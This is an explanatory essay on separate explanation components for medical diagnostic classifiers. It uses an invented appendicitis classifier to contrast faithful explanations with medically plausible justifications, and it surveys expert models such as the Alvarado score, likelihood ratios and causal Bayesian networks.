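# Explaining a medical classifier's diagnosis with a separate component: expert knowledge, justification and faithfulness

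## Why a diagnosis and its explanation may come from different components

A diagnostic classifier, or prediction component, is a program that takes a patient's recorded findings and returns a diagnosis or a probability for one. Many classifiers are too complicated for a doctor to follow, so their builders often add a second program, the explanation component, which produces reasons for the doctor to read. Because the two components do different jobs and may use different information, the reasons can be medically sound and still reveal little about how the classifier reached its answer.

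Appendicitis, an inflammation of the appendix, is a useful example because doctors know a great deal about it but still find it hard to diagnose early. They rely on symptoms and how these develop, laboratory tests and imaging. According to *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, the common clinical and laboratory measurements are mostly non-specific, meaning that other illnesses can produce the same results. Ultrasound results depend on who performs the scan, and computed tomography exposes a child to radiation. No single finding is enough for a diagnosis, so using a statistical model to combine findings is an obvious approach. In *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Diagnosis, Management and Severity*, Marcinkevics, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to do this on the records of 430 children and adolescents, using history,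 examination, laboratory values and ultrasound.

### What a classifier does with one child

The child and the classifier in this example are invented. An eleven-year-old has pain that moved to the lower right abdomen, tenderness there, nausea and a temperature of 37.9 °C. The white cell count is 14.5 × 10^9/L, and 80% of those cells are neutrophils, a type whose numbers rise in bacterial infection. The child has no rebound tenderness (pain when the examiner releases pressure on the abdomen) and no loss of appetite, and someone has already called a surgeon.

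Classifier A has four inputs, each of which is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not:

log-odds = −3.0 + 2.5 (surgeon called) + 1.0 (raised white cells) + 0.8 (tenderness) + 0.5 (pain moved)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They can be any real number, so a model can add up evidence on this scale without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. Log-odds L convert back to a probability p with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

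All four statements are true of the child, so the sum is 1.8, which corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 and a probability of 0.86. If none of the four were true, the sum would be −3.0 and the probability about 0.05. The nausea, the temperature, the neutrophils and the two absent signs don't affect the result, because classifier A has no input for them.

Next to the probability, an explanation component displays the sentence "Appendicitis is likely because the white cell count is raised, the lower right abdomen is tender and the pain moved there", which does not mention the surgeon.

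| Input | Added to the log-odds | Factor on the odds | In the displayed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon called | 2.5 | 12.2 | No |
| Raised white cells | 1.0 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Tenderness | 0.8 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Pain moved | 0.5 | 1.6 | Yes |

An input like "surgeon called" could get a large weight because staff call a surgeon when they already suspect appendicitis, and they are often right, so the call and the diagnosis go together in past records. Such an input is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the diagnosis in the data without being medical evidence for it. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well this kind of information predicts outcomes. Its models were trained on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data that resulted from clinicians' actions, up to the charges from the first day.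 For death in hospital, the models reached an AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients), which is close to published models that used the full medical record. Appendicitis was not among the outcomes, so the study can't confirm a weight of 2.5, but it does make a large weight plausible.

Working systems have more inputs, and their arithmetic is much harder to read. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) presents one called ClaMPAPP, for children with suspected appendicitis. A language model turns a written note into a table of values, and a fixed set of checks removes the implausible ones. XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then computes the risk. The language model writes a report that sets the risk beside the extracted findings, so the report and the risk come from different components. One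 of the variables the language model extracts is the child's length of stay, which nobody knows on arrival. A list of inputs cannot show whether that value affects the prediction.

On 301 children from a second hospital, ClaMPAPP identified 215 of 230 cases of appendicitis but also wrongly flagged 43 of the 71 children who did not have it. Bateni and Abdolali had generated the notes from the hospitals' tables, and they expect real notes to be harder. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the children to whom it assigns a probability of 0.86, about 86 in 100 have the disease. ClaMPAPP's raw probabilities were not well calibrated at either hospital, and Bateni and Abdolali advise treating them as relative risks.

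### Why doctors ask for reasons

A doctor given a probability of 0.86 must still decide what to do about one child, who may be one of the exceptions. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, argue that without reasons, users cannot reject a wrong recommendation and are reluctant to accept a right one. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, started from the observation that physicians ask a human consultant whether some factor was considered, or how much a particular finding mattered. A program that relies on rules of thumb will eventually be used on an unusual patient for whom a rule fails, and a doctor who can see the rule has a chance of noticing.

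Recent interviews with clinicians mostly agree. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians wanted explanations that fit their own mental model, and one senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, adds that clinicians must be able to justify a decision to themselves and to their patients.

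Clinicians disagree about whether they need an explanation, though. Most of those in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, who discussed software that reads electrocardiograms, did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm decided, as long as someone guaranteed high accuracy. One said they would rather know less in daily practice. This view depends largely on the guarantee, which a doctor at ClaMPAPP's second hospital, where there were 43 false alarms among 71 children, would not have. That doctor would need some way to tell which alarms were correct.

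### Two questions about the same diagnosis

A doctor who asks "why?" about a system's diagnosis may be asking why the diagnosis is right or why the system output it. The answer to the first question is a justification, an argument from the patient's findings and medical knowledge to the conclusion. A surgeon who had never seen classifier A could give a good one. The answer to the second question has to be about the program. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the classifier's output.

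Researchers have warned for years against confusing faithfulness with correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition, which separates faithfulness from the property of giving a correct argument for the task. Camburu points out that the correct argument does not depend on the model's decision process. A classifier can reach the right diagnosis in a way that no textbook describes, and the textbook argument will then be true of the patient but won't explain how the classifier reached the diagnosis.

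*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. In a medical system, the relevant reader has medical knowledge, so plausibility and justification tend to go together. But an explanation can be plausible without being justified, since a smooth argument with a false premise may persuade a tired doctor.

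The sentence on the child's screen is plausible and works well as a justification, because doctors associate raised white cells, tenderness and moving pain with appendicitis. The Alvarado score, a points system for the disease, counts each of them. But the sentence describes classifier A poorly because it leaves out the largest term in the sum. "Appendicitis is likely because someone called a surgeon" would be a more faithful account of the biggest influence on the output, but a very poor justification, since calling a surgeon has no effect on the appendix.

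Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that even an experienced doctor cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. They argue that people who understood the model would not need the explanation, so human judgement of its quality measures plausibility. They regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying reasons for the model's own. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a clinical counterpart, the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations, even of incorrect advice, create unwarranted trust in the system. Fluent writing increases this risk. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that language models' persuasive explanations can hide spurious correlations.

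Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, because it approximates what the model does, and they ask researchers to judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. By that standard, an explanation of classifier A could omit the 0.5 for moving pain without much harm, but it could hardly omit the 2.5.

### From replayed rules to separate explanations

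Early medical programs did not have this problem in the same form. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised physicians on infections using if-then rules that experts had supplied. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how it explained its reasoning. While running, MYCIN recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and whether each rule succeeded. If it requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the user could type WHY. The program printed an English translation of the rule that needed the fact: if the organism has certain features and the infection did not start in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or "You said so" if the user had entered the fact.

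This kind of replay is faithful almost by construction, because it shows the rules that the program ran. But Scott and colleagues wrote that printing the rules is enough provided that they adequately show why the program took an action.

Swartout found a medical program that did not meet that condition. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess, and could translate its own code into English. If a user asked about calcium, it would reply, in effect, that it sets a reduction factor to 0.75 when the level in the blood is above 10. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction in the dose. The program could not answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make the heart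 more sensitive to the drug. The programmers had known this when they wrote the code, but the code did not need to include it to run correctly. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why baking powder is in the recipe.

A faithful replay can also pass on a mistake. The old program treated poor thyroid function as one of the factors that make the heart more sensitive to digitalis. It listed the steps of its thyroid check accurately, but those steps would not have helped a doctor object to that classification. Swartout later concluded that the thyroid did not belong among those factors, because it tends to affect how fast the body gets rid of the drug.

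His remedy, XPLAIN, generated the advisory program automatically and kept a record of how it did so. The system started from a model of causes and effects in the body and general principles of treatment. One principle was roughly that if a finding causes some danger and the drug causes the same danger, a patient with the finding should get less of the drug. XPLAIN matched this against its causal facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both fitted, and wrote the code that checks for each. A user who asked why the program needed the potassium level then got the medical reason. Low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm by the same mechanism, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low.

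XPLAIN's justification thus remained linked to the program, because the argument shown on the screen was the one from which the code had been derived. Prepared text has no such link. Swartout had pointed out that a programmer can change the code without updating the text, so the explanation no longer matches what the program does.

Later designs deliberately loosened the link between diagnosis and explanation. Lacave and Diez describe how Wick and Thompson's "reconstructive explanation" treated reasoning and explaining as two independent tasks, on the ground that human experts do not recite every step either. Machine learning then removed the source XPLAIN had relied on, the programmer's reasons. When a fitting procedure derives a weight of 2.5 for a surgeon's call from old records, there is no programmer's reason to write down, so an argument in medical terms has to be produced separately.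 One way, which Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, is to train a text generator on human-written explanations. They note that plausibility dominates in such a design and that it does not guarantee faithfulness.

### A legal proposal to keep the two systems apart

Some arguments for separation also come from law. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) asked what kind of explanation courts and regulators could reasonably demand. They argued that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, and proposed that regulation treat the explanation system as distinct from the AI system. One practical advantage is that a company could then explain a decision without revealing how its product works.

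The proposal requires the explanation to be faithful to the classifier. The classifier takes a patient's data, x, and returns a prediction, ŷ, which its designer wants to match the true diagnosis, y. The designer of the explanation system has to supply a rule that people can understand and that takes the same x and returns its own prediction, ỹ. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ and ŷ agree for this patient and continue to agree when x changes slightly. It therefore has to match the classifier even when the classifier is wrong, whereas a justification has to match medical knowledge. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that an inspector could count how often the two predictions agree and identify the cases where they differ, and they ask policy makers for guidelines to ensure that explanation systems are faithful. The proposal accepts that the rule and the classifier may work in quite different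 ways inside even when their predictions agree.

That comparison can't be made for the sentence on the child's screen. The sentence lists three findings but gives no rule, so it doesn't predict anything about a similar child who lacks one of them. A doctor can agree with all of it and learn nothing about the 2.5. Together, the three findings add 2.3, which is not enough to cancel the starting value of −3.0.

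If the doctor takes the 0.86 as a second opinion on a colleague's suspicion of appendicitis, they will be counting one judgement twice. More than half of the rise in log-odds from −3.0 to 1.8 came from that same suspicion, which reached the classifier as a call to a surgeon. The three clinical findings on the screen would nevertheless appear to support the second opinion. Classifier A's formula is short enough for its builders to read the call's weight directly. With a model like ClaMPAPP's, they would have to run tests of faithfulness to find the input that the explanation leaves out.

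## Writing down the expert knowledge an explanation must fit

A doctor who reads the sentence on the child's screen compares it with what they know about appendicitis. To make the same comparison for thousands of explanations, a developer first needs someone to write that knowledge down. The written version is called an expert model, and an explanation that agrees with it has expert consistency. An expert model can be a points score, a table of probabilities, a network of causes and effects, a medical vocabulary or a list of criteria. Each form can be used to detect only some mistakes. A points score, for instance, can't show that an explanation reverses cause and effect.

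### The Alvarado score

The Alvarado score, which dates from 1986, adds up points for three symptoms, three signs and two blood results.

| Finding | Points available | The child's points |
|---|---|---|
| Pain that moved to the lower right abdomen | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of appetite | 1 | 0 |
| Nausea or vomiting | 1 | 1 |
| Tenderness in the lower right abdomen | 2 | 2 |
| Rebound tenderness | 1 | 0 |
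| Raised temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Raised white cell count | 2 | 2 |
| Raised share of neutrophils | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

In *How to improve the clinical diagnosis of acute appendicitis*, Alvarado sets the threshold for fever at 37.3 °C by mouth, so the child's 37.9 °C earns the temperature point. The child's total is in the top group under the usual reading, in which 1 to 4 points mean a low probability of appendicitis, 5 or 6 an uncertain one and 7 to 10 a high one.

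As an expert model, the score lists eight findings that support a diagnosis of appendicitis and roughly weights them by importance. The three findings in the sentence on the screen account for 5 of the child's 8 points, which a program could calculate automatically. But the score can't count evidence against the disease. A missing sign adds no points, even if nearly all children with appendicitis have it.

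In *The Value of the Alvarado Score for the Diagnosis of Acute Appendicitis*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2023) pooled 19 studies of the score in children. They found an average sensitivity of 76% (the share of children with appendicitis whom the score flags) and an average specificity of 71% (the share of children without it whom the score does not flag), but sensitivity in the individual studies ranged from 24% to 94%. In two of the studies, the comparison group consisted of children with a mild form of appendicitis, so those studies measured whether the score can distinguish stages of the disease.

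More recent results for the Alvarado score are no better. Al Habahbeh, Abukaff and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of the Alvarado Score in Diagnosing Appendicitis Among Children Versus Adults*, found an AUC of 0.732 among 201 children at a hospital in Amman. They included only patients with a laboratory examination of the appendix, which leaves out children who got better without surgery. For the high threshold, they report a sensitivity of 55.7% in the text and 74.6% in a table, possibly because a score of exactly 7 counts as high in only one of the two figures. Tchouala Tchakoute, Iuhas and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Alvarado Score with Alternative Diagnostic Tools*, advise against using the score alone and prefer tools such as the Pediatric Appendicitis Risk Calculator, which returns a probability for each child instead of a points total.

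So an explanation can match the Alvarado score even when the diagnosis is wrong. Of every 100 children without appendicitis, the score would flag about 29, and someone could write an explanation consistent with the score for each of them.

### How much each finding counts

A likelihood ratio is a more precise way to write down the importance of a finding. It compares how often the finding occurs in children with and without the disease:

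LR = P(finding | appendicitis) / P(finding | no appendicitis)

A ratio of 3 means that the finding is three times as common among children with appendicitis, and it multiplies the odds of appendicitis by 3. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is useless for this purpose, and a ratio below 1 means that it counts against the disease. The natural logarithm of the ratio is the weight of evidence:

weight = ln[P(finding | appendicitis) / P(finding | no appendicitis)]

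Weights add to the log-odds, as classifier A's numbers do, so a developer can compare the classifier's 1.0 for raised white cells with a published weight. The two can differ even in a good classifier, because a fitted number also depends on the classifier's other inputs.

*Does This Child Have Appendicitis?* (Bundy, Byerley and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies of children and calculates likelihood ratios for symptoms, signs and blood tests. RCEMLearning's *Likelihood Ratios*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, lists further ratios from a meta-analysis that was not specific to children. Together, the two sources cover five of the child's findings, which the table ranks by the size of their weights, ignoring sign.

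| The child's finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebound tenderness | 0.28 | −1.27 | Bundy and colleagues |
| Raised white cell count | 3.47 | +1.24 | RCEMLearning |
| Fever | 3.4 | +1.22 | Bundy and colleagues |
| Pain that moved | 2.06 | +0.72 | RCEMLearning |
| Pain in the lower right abdomen | 1.2 | +0.18 | Bundy and colleagues |

The finding with the largest weight is the absence of a sign, which counts against appendicitis. The Alvarado score assigns that absence zero points, and the sentence on the screen doesn't mention it. Other negative findings can carry even more weight. Bundy and colleagues give a ratio of 0.06, or a weight of −2.8, for a neutrophil count of 6.75 × 10^9/L or lower. No single positive finding in the table could cancel that weight, though it doesn't apply to this child, whose count is 11.6.

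The top three weights are too close together for their order to mean much. The 95% interval for white cells, for example, runs from 1.55 to 7.77. The ratios also depend on which children the researchers studied. Bundy and colleagues' ratio for fever describes children with abdominal pain, whereas their ratio for rebound tenderness describes children already suspected of having appendicitis. *The CHANSE score* reports on 142 children, 84 of them with appendicitis, and finds no significant difference between the groups in fever, moving pain or tenderness in the lower right abdomen. One likely reason is that such findings lead doctors to suspect appendicitis. If nearly every child in a study has tenderness, it can't distinguish children with appendicitis from those without it. An expert model therefore needs to record the population behind each ratio.

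### Findings that occur together

If 30 in 100 children like this one have appendicitis, the odds are 0.43. The five weights in the table add up to 2.10, which multiplies the odds by 8.2 and gives a probability of 78%. Pooled likelihood ratios for a high Alvarado score give lower probabilities. Bai and colleagues' estimate of 2.43 gives 51%, and an estimate of 4.2 from an earlier meta-analysis, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, gives 64%.

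The gap has several causes, including the different populations and the detail lost in a points total. Adding the weights is also doubtful, because it is correct only if the findings are independent within each group. Among children with appendicitis, knowing about one finding must not change the probability of another, and the same must hold among children without it. The white cell and neutrophil findings clearly violate this condition, since neutrophils are white cells.

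As an invented example, suppose each of the two blood results is raised in 80% of children with appendicitis and 25% of children without it, which gives each a ratio of 3.2. If the results were independent, the ratio for the pair would be 3.2 × 3.2 = 10.2. But suppose that when the white cells are raised, the neutrophils are also raised in 95% of the children with appendicitis and 80% of the others. Both results are then raised in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the first group and 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% of the second, so the ratio for the pair is only 3.8. Starting from a probability of 30%, simple addition gives 81% and the correct calculation gives 62%. Addition gives too high a probability because it counts the second result in full, although most of its information was already in the first.

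Findings that go together do not always have this effect. RCEMLearning gives a ratio of 23.3 for raised white cells combined with raised C-reactive protein, another sign of inflammation, while the separate ratios multiply to only 8.3. This can happen if other illnesses often raise one of the two but rarely both. The interval around the 23.3 is very wide (6.9 to 84.8), so the true figure may be much lower. Still, developers need to know which findings share a cause, because they can't correct for overlap by shrinking every weight a little.

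### Adding the states between disease and symptom

*A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (Schwartz, Baron and Clarke, 2013) describes a 1980s system that represents these shared causes explicitly. It uses Bayes' theorem, which combines how common each disease is with how likely the disease is to produce the patient's findings. The model inserts intermediate states of the body, called pathstates, between the disease and the symptoms. For example, appendicitis can disturb the stomach and bowels, and that disturbance can cause both nausea and loss of appetite, so the two symptoms often occur together. Once the disturbance is present, the model treats them as independent.

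Let p be the probability that appendicitis causes the disturbance, q the probability that the disturbance causes loss of appetite, and r the probability that it causes nausea. The probability of both symptoms in a patient with appendicitis is p × q × r. A model that assumed the symptoms were independent given appendicitis would use (p × q) × (p × r), which counts p twice and underestimates the probability of both symptoms.

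The double counting appears when we compare two diseases. Suppose the disturbance occurs in 60% of appendicitis cases and 30% of cases of another illness, and that q is 0.8 and r is 0.7 for both. For a patient with both symptoms, the causal model gives 0.336 and 0.168, a ratio of 2 in favour of appendicitis. The independent model gives 0.202 and 0.050, a ratio of 4, because it counts the single disturbance behind both symptoms twice.

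The child has nausea but a normal appetite. In the independent model, the normal appetite is evidence against appendicitis and lowers the ratio to about 1.4. In the causal model, the ratio stays at 2, because the nausea already shows that the disturbance is present, and whether the disturbance also affects appetite does not depend on which disease caused it. This leaves out other causes of nausea, which the full model includes by giving each symptom a background probability that depends on age and sex. An explanation that listed the child's appetite as a reason to doubt appendicitis would fit the independent model but not the causal one.

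The model also represents severity. Irritation of the abdominal lining starts with tenderness. If it becomes moderate, guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) is likely, and if it becomes severe, rebound tenderness should appear as well. The severe state can arise only from the milder ones. Every link also changes with time, from the first symptom up to 132 hours later. The child's tenderness without rebound could therefore be early appendicitis. The published weight of −1.27 for absent rebound is the same however long the child has been ill.

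One expert supplied the numbers by drawing a graph of each link's strength over time, and the finished model covered six diseases, 19 symptoms and 32 pathstates. Schwartz and colleagues worried about asking him for the probabilities of pathstates, which nobody observes directly, and acknowledged that they had no independent evidence that these states exist. As a check, they asked him how likely appendicitis was to cause each symptom and compared his answers with the model's. The two sets of figures overlapped substantially, but the model's tended to be lower. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that he may not have realised how quickly a product shrinks when every factor is below 1.

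They then tested the model on 100 recorded cases of appendicitis and 100 of non-specific abdominal pain. The comparison model used the same probability for each individual symptom but assumed that symptoms were independent, so the two models differed only in how they combined symptoms. The causal model was better calibrated, with an error of 0.0735 against 0.0785. The difference was statistically significant, but the improvement was only about 6%, and the test covered only two of the six diseases. This is modest evidence that intermediate states make diagnosis more accurate. For judging explanations, the more important gain is that the model contains a chain of causes that someone can check an explanation against.

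A diagram with arrows doesn't necessarily provide such a chain. Reddan, Corness and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Approach to Predicting Acute Appendicitis Using Ultrasonographic and Clinical Variables*, built a Bayesian network to predict appendicitis in children from expert opinion, published figures and hospital data. Its arrows run from findings such as nausea and fever, through four summary indices, to appendicitis. This is a reasonable way to calculate a probability, and the network still works when some test results are missing. But nausea doesn't cause appendicitis, so the arrows can't confirm a causal explanation. The researchers tried the network only on made-up scenarios and planned to test it on patients later.

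### Checking the reasons in free text

Scores and networks work on findings that are already in a table. Explanations for doctors usually consist of sentences, so a program must first recognise the findings in them. One tool for this is an ontology, a standard vocabulary that also records how its terms are related. The Human Phenotype Ontology has more than 13,000 terms for abnormalities seen in human disease, and its database records how often they occur in particular diseases.

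Marro, Collias and colleagues (2023), in *On the Automatic Assessment of Natural Language Expert Explanations in Medicine*, used it to score the reasons doctors gave for diagnoses. They started from 621 fictional cases from Spanish medical examinations, with explanations by volunteer doctors, and kept the 206 that were about choosing a diagnosis. Their program finds the symptoms in the case, matches them to ontology terms and scores each possible reason by fixed rules:

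- A symptom of the correct disease scores 1 point, plus 1 if it occurs in more than 70% of patients.
- If none of the rival diseases has the symptom, it scores another point, plus 1 more if it is rare (under 30%).
- If a rival disease shares the symptom, it loses a point.
- A symptom of a rival disease that the patient does not have scores 1 point if it is common, because its absence helps to rule the rival out. Otherwise it loses a point.

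In a hypothetical case, the correct answer is appendicitis, the only rival is gastroenteritis, and the ontology lists abdominal pain as common in both. If a child has abdominal pain, it scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen would score 3 if it were common in appendicitis and not listed for gastroenteritis. The absence of diarrhoea would score 1 if diarrhoea were common in gastroenteritis and not listed for appendicitis. Unlike the Alvarado score, these rules add points for a relevant absence.

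The program needs the correct diagnosis before it can score anything, so it suits marking student answers better than checking a live prediction. It also handles only symptoms, so for appendicitis it would exclude the two blood results, which make up 3 of the child's 8 Alvarado points.

The language processing is another weak point. Marro and colleagues relied on an earlier system that placed the right ontology term among its top five suggestions only 53% of the time. Their best model for matching sentences in the explanation to sentences in the case reached an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 combines missed and false matches, and 1 is perfect). They did not compare the scores for reasons with doctors' ratings. In their worked example, the patient has a skin disease, and the program suggests mentioning that he has no abnormality of the hair, which would help rule out a rival diagnosis. But the case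 notes describe slight excess hair on his cheeks, which the program seems not to have recognized as a hair abnormality.

Another approach is to ask specialists what a good explanation would mention. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven tasks, three of them medical: predicting sepsis, predicting cardiac arrest and finding safe areas to cut during gallbladder surgery. A language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task, such as the greater risk of sepsis in patients over 65. Specialists then removed, added and refined criteria, leaving about 90% of the draft unchanged. That may mean the drafts were good, but people also tend to accept a reasonable list more readily than they notice what is missing.

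A second language model does the scoring. It splits an explanation into separate claims, merges repetitions and rejects claims that the patient's data do not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. It then groups the remaining claims by criterion and judges whether each group matches its criterion completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Each claim receives the best score among its groups, and a rejected or unrelated claim receives 0. The explanation's score is the average over its n claims:

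score = (claim 1 + claim 2 + … + claim n) / n

This score is an average over the claims an explanation makes, so it doesn't penalize omissions. Suppose specialists had written criteria for appendicitis that covered white cells, tenderness and moving pain. The sentence on the child's screen makes three claims, all of which match, so it would score 1.0 despite omitting the fever and the absent rebound. If the explanation component added that someone had called a surgeon, that claim would match no criterion and the score would fall to 0.75, even though the explanation would be more faithful to classifier A.

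Specialists may also accept such inputs as medical evidence. The sepsis criteria in *T-FIX* include early clinical actions, which reflect what staff already suspect, as the call to the surgeon does. An explanation that cited such an action would pass as expert reasoning, and nobody would notice that the classifier was relying on the staff's suspicions.

Havaldar and colleagues scored explanations from six language models available in January 2026, each given four styles of instruction. Average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis, while most were well above 0.6 for cosmology and psychology. They found no consistent link between a model's accuracy and how well its explanations matched the criteria. To validate the scoring, trained doctoral students checked 35 explanations, and specialists reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task. The specialists largely agreed with the scoring, though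 in medicine this took extra rounds of adjustment because one medical statement often combines several symptoms.

### Four checks of expert consistency

"Consistent with expert knowledge" can mean very different things depending on the expert model behind it. It helps to separate four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What the explanation must do | What the expert model must contain | An explanation that fails here |
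|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Give recognised medical findings as its reasons | A list of terms, such as an ontology | "Appendicitis is likely because someone called a surgeon" |
| Direction | Present each finding as evidence for or against the disease correctly | The sign of each weight | "Appendicitis is likely because there is no rebound tenderness" |
| Completeness | Include every important finding | The size of each weight and a cut-off for importance | "Appendicitis is likely because the white cell count is raised" |
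| Causal story | Connect the findings in a way the body allows | A causal model | "The raised white cells made the pain move" |

The sentence on the child's screen passes the vocabulary and direction checks. The completeness check requires a cut-off for how large a weight counts as important. With a cut-off of 1 in either direction, the sentence fails because it omits the fever (+1.22) and the absent rebound (−1.27). With a cut-off of 1.25, only the absent rebound would be missing. Given the uncertainty in the ratios, those two weights are practically the same size, so a developer should set the cut-off with doctors and avoid placing it between findings of similar weight.

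The causal check does not apply to the sentence, since it lists findings without connecting them. The sentence would have to state a causal link, such as "inflammation of the appendix has irritated the lining of the abdomen, which makes the lower right side tender". A developer could require explanations to include such links, but each added link could be wrong, and the expert model must be good enough to catch the errors.

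An Alvarado-style list is enough for the vocabulary check and, for findings that are present, the direction check. Adding likelihood ratios makes the completeness check possible, at least for findings that don't overlap much. Marro and colleagues' rules check direction and can suggest missing reasons. *T-FIX* checks whether the stated claims are relevant and correctly interpreted, but not whether they are complete. Of the expert models described here, only Schwartz and colleagues' model represents the path from appendicitis to its symptoms in enough detail for a causal check.

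None of the four checks uses classifier A's formula. An explanation component could pass them all with a fuller account of the child's illness that never mentions the surgeon. The vocabulary check would even reject a sentence that mentioned the surgeon.

### When experts disagree or guidelines change

Doctors disagree about some of what an expert model has to settle, including cut-offs. The Alvarado score counts a temperature of 37.3 °C as raised, while Reddan and colleagues' network uses 38 °C, so the child has a fever by the first standard but not by the second. The practical response is to run the check with both cut-offs. Without the temperature point, the child's Alvarado score falls from 8 to 7, which is still in the high group, so the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion for this child. It does affect the completeness check, because leaving the fever out of an explanation is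 an omission only under the 37.3 °C cut-off.

Experts may also disagree about which findings matter most. Havaldar and colleagues designed their criteria to be replaceable, so a hospital can score explanations by its own specialists' priorities. Their specialists reached agreement, but there were only a few for each task. If two groups of surgeons disagree, a developer can score the explanations against each group's list and report both results. Averaging the lists would produce a standard that neither group accepts. If experts can't agree whether a finding counts for or against the disease, the developer should leave it out of the direction check until there is better evidence.

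Medical knowledge also changes while a system is in use. Many doctors have considered an appendix inflamed if it measures at least 6 mm across on ultrasound. Tchouala Tchakoute and colleagues report that this rule produces false alarms, because harmless conditions can also widen the appendix, and that a division into three bands is becoming more common. Below 6 mm, the appendix is normal unless there are other signs of inflammation. From 6 to 8 mm, the result is uncertain without such signs, and above 8 mm it strongly supports appendicitis. The sentence "the appendix measures 7 mm, which indicates appendicitis" passes the direction check under the old rule, but overstates the evidence under the new one unless the scan shows other signs of inflammation.

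A system's consistency score could therefore drop even though neither the classifier nor the explanation component had changed. To tell such a drop from a real fault, the developer has to store the version of the expert model with every result and record the source, date, cut-off and patient population for each statement in that model. When a guideline changes, the developer can replace the affected statements, check the old explanations against the new version and ask doctors to review those whose results change.

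## Choosing what the explanation component may see

The four checks of expert consistency compare an explanation with medical knowledge. Whether the explanation can also reflect the classifier depends on what information the developer gives the explanation component. A component that can't detect the 2.5 for the surgeon's call can't report it. The three main designs would each give the component different information about the child.

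| Design | What the explanation component receives |
|---|---|
| Case and answer | The child's findings and the probability of 0.86 |
| Measurements | The same, plus the results of probing the classifier, such as 2.5 for the surgeon's call |
| Internal features | Intermediate values from which the classifier computes its answer |

### Only the case and the answer

In the simplest design, the explanation component builds an argument from the patient's findings to the diagnosis after the classifier has finished. The idea is older than modern machine learning. Reggia, Perricone and colleagues (1985) called the aim "plausible justifications" in the subtitle of *Answer Justification in Diagnostic Expert Systems*. Another early example is Wick and Thompson's *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989).

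Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, the steps the expert system took, from the line of explanation, the steps the user sees. MYCIN's explanations were an edited version of its line of reasoning. In reconstructive explanation, a separate program takes some elements of the reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, adding other knowledge where needed. The explanation program may therefore receive slightly more than the case and the answer. Wick compares the program to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from sources such as textbooks. If the original reasoning is too complicated for a user, the program can substitute an easier route to the same conclusion.

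The easier route can help a doctor decide whether the diagnosis is right. It is less useful for finding a mistake in the original reasoning, because the system never took that route. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues objected on more practical grounds that finding a causal chain from the data to the conclusion repeats much of the expert system's work. They instead had the expert system fill in a second record, designed for explanation, while it reasons. This works if the program's steps correspond to things a person can name, which is rarely true of a large trained classifier.

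In *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results*, Luo (2018) applied the same division of labour to machine learning. The classifier combined eight boosted regression trees and four random forests (both methods pool many decision trees) to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within a year. A separate program searched the training patients' records for rules. One rule was that a patient who has taken an ACE inhibitor, a drug used mainly for high blood pressure and heart failure, and has had a body mass index of at least 35 will be diagnosed with diabetes. The program learned these rules from the patients' actual outcomes, without using the classifier's outputs.

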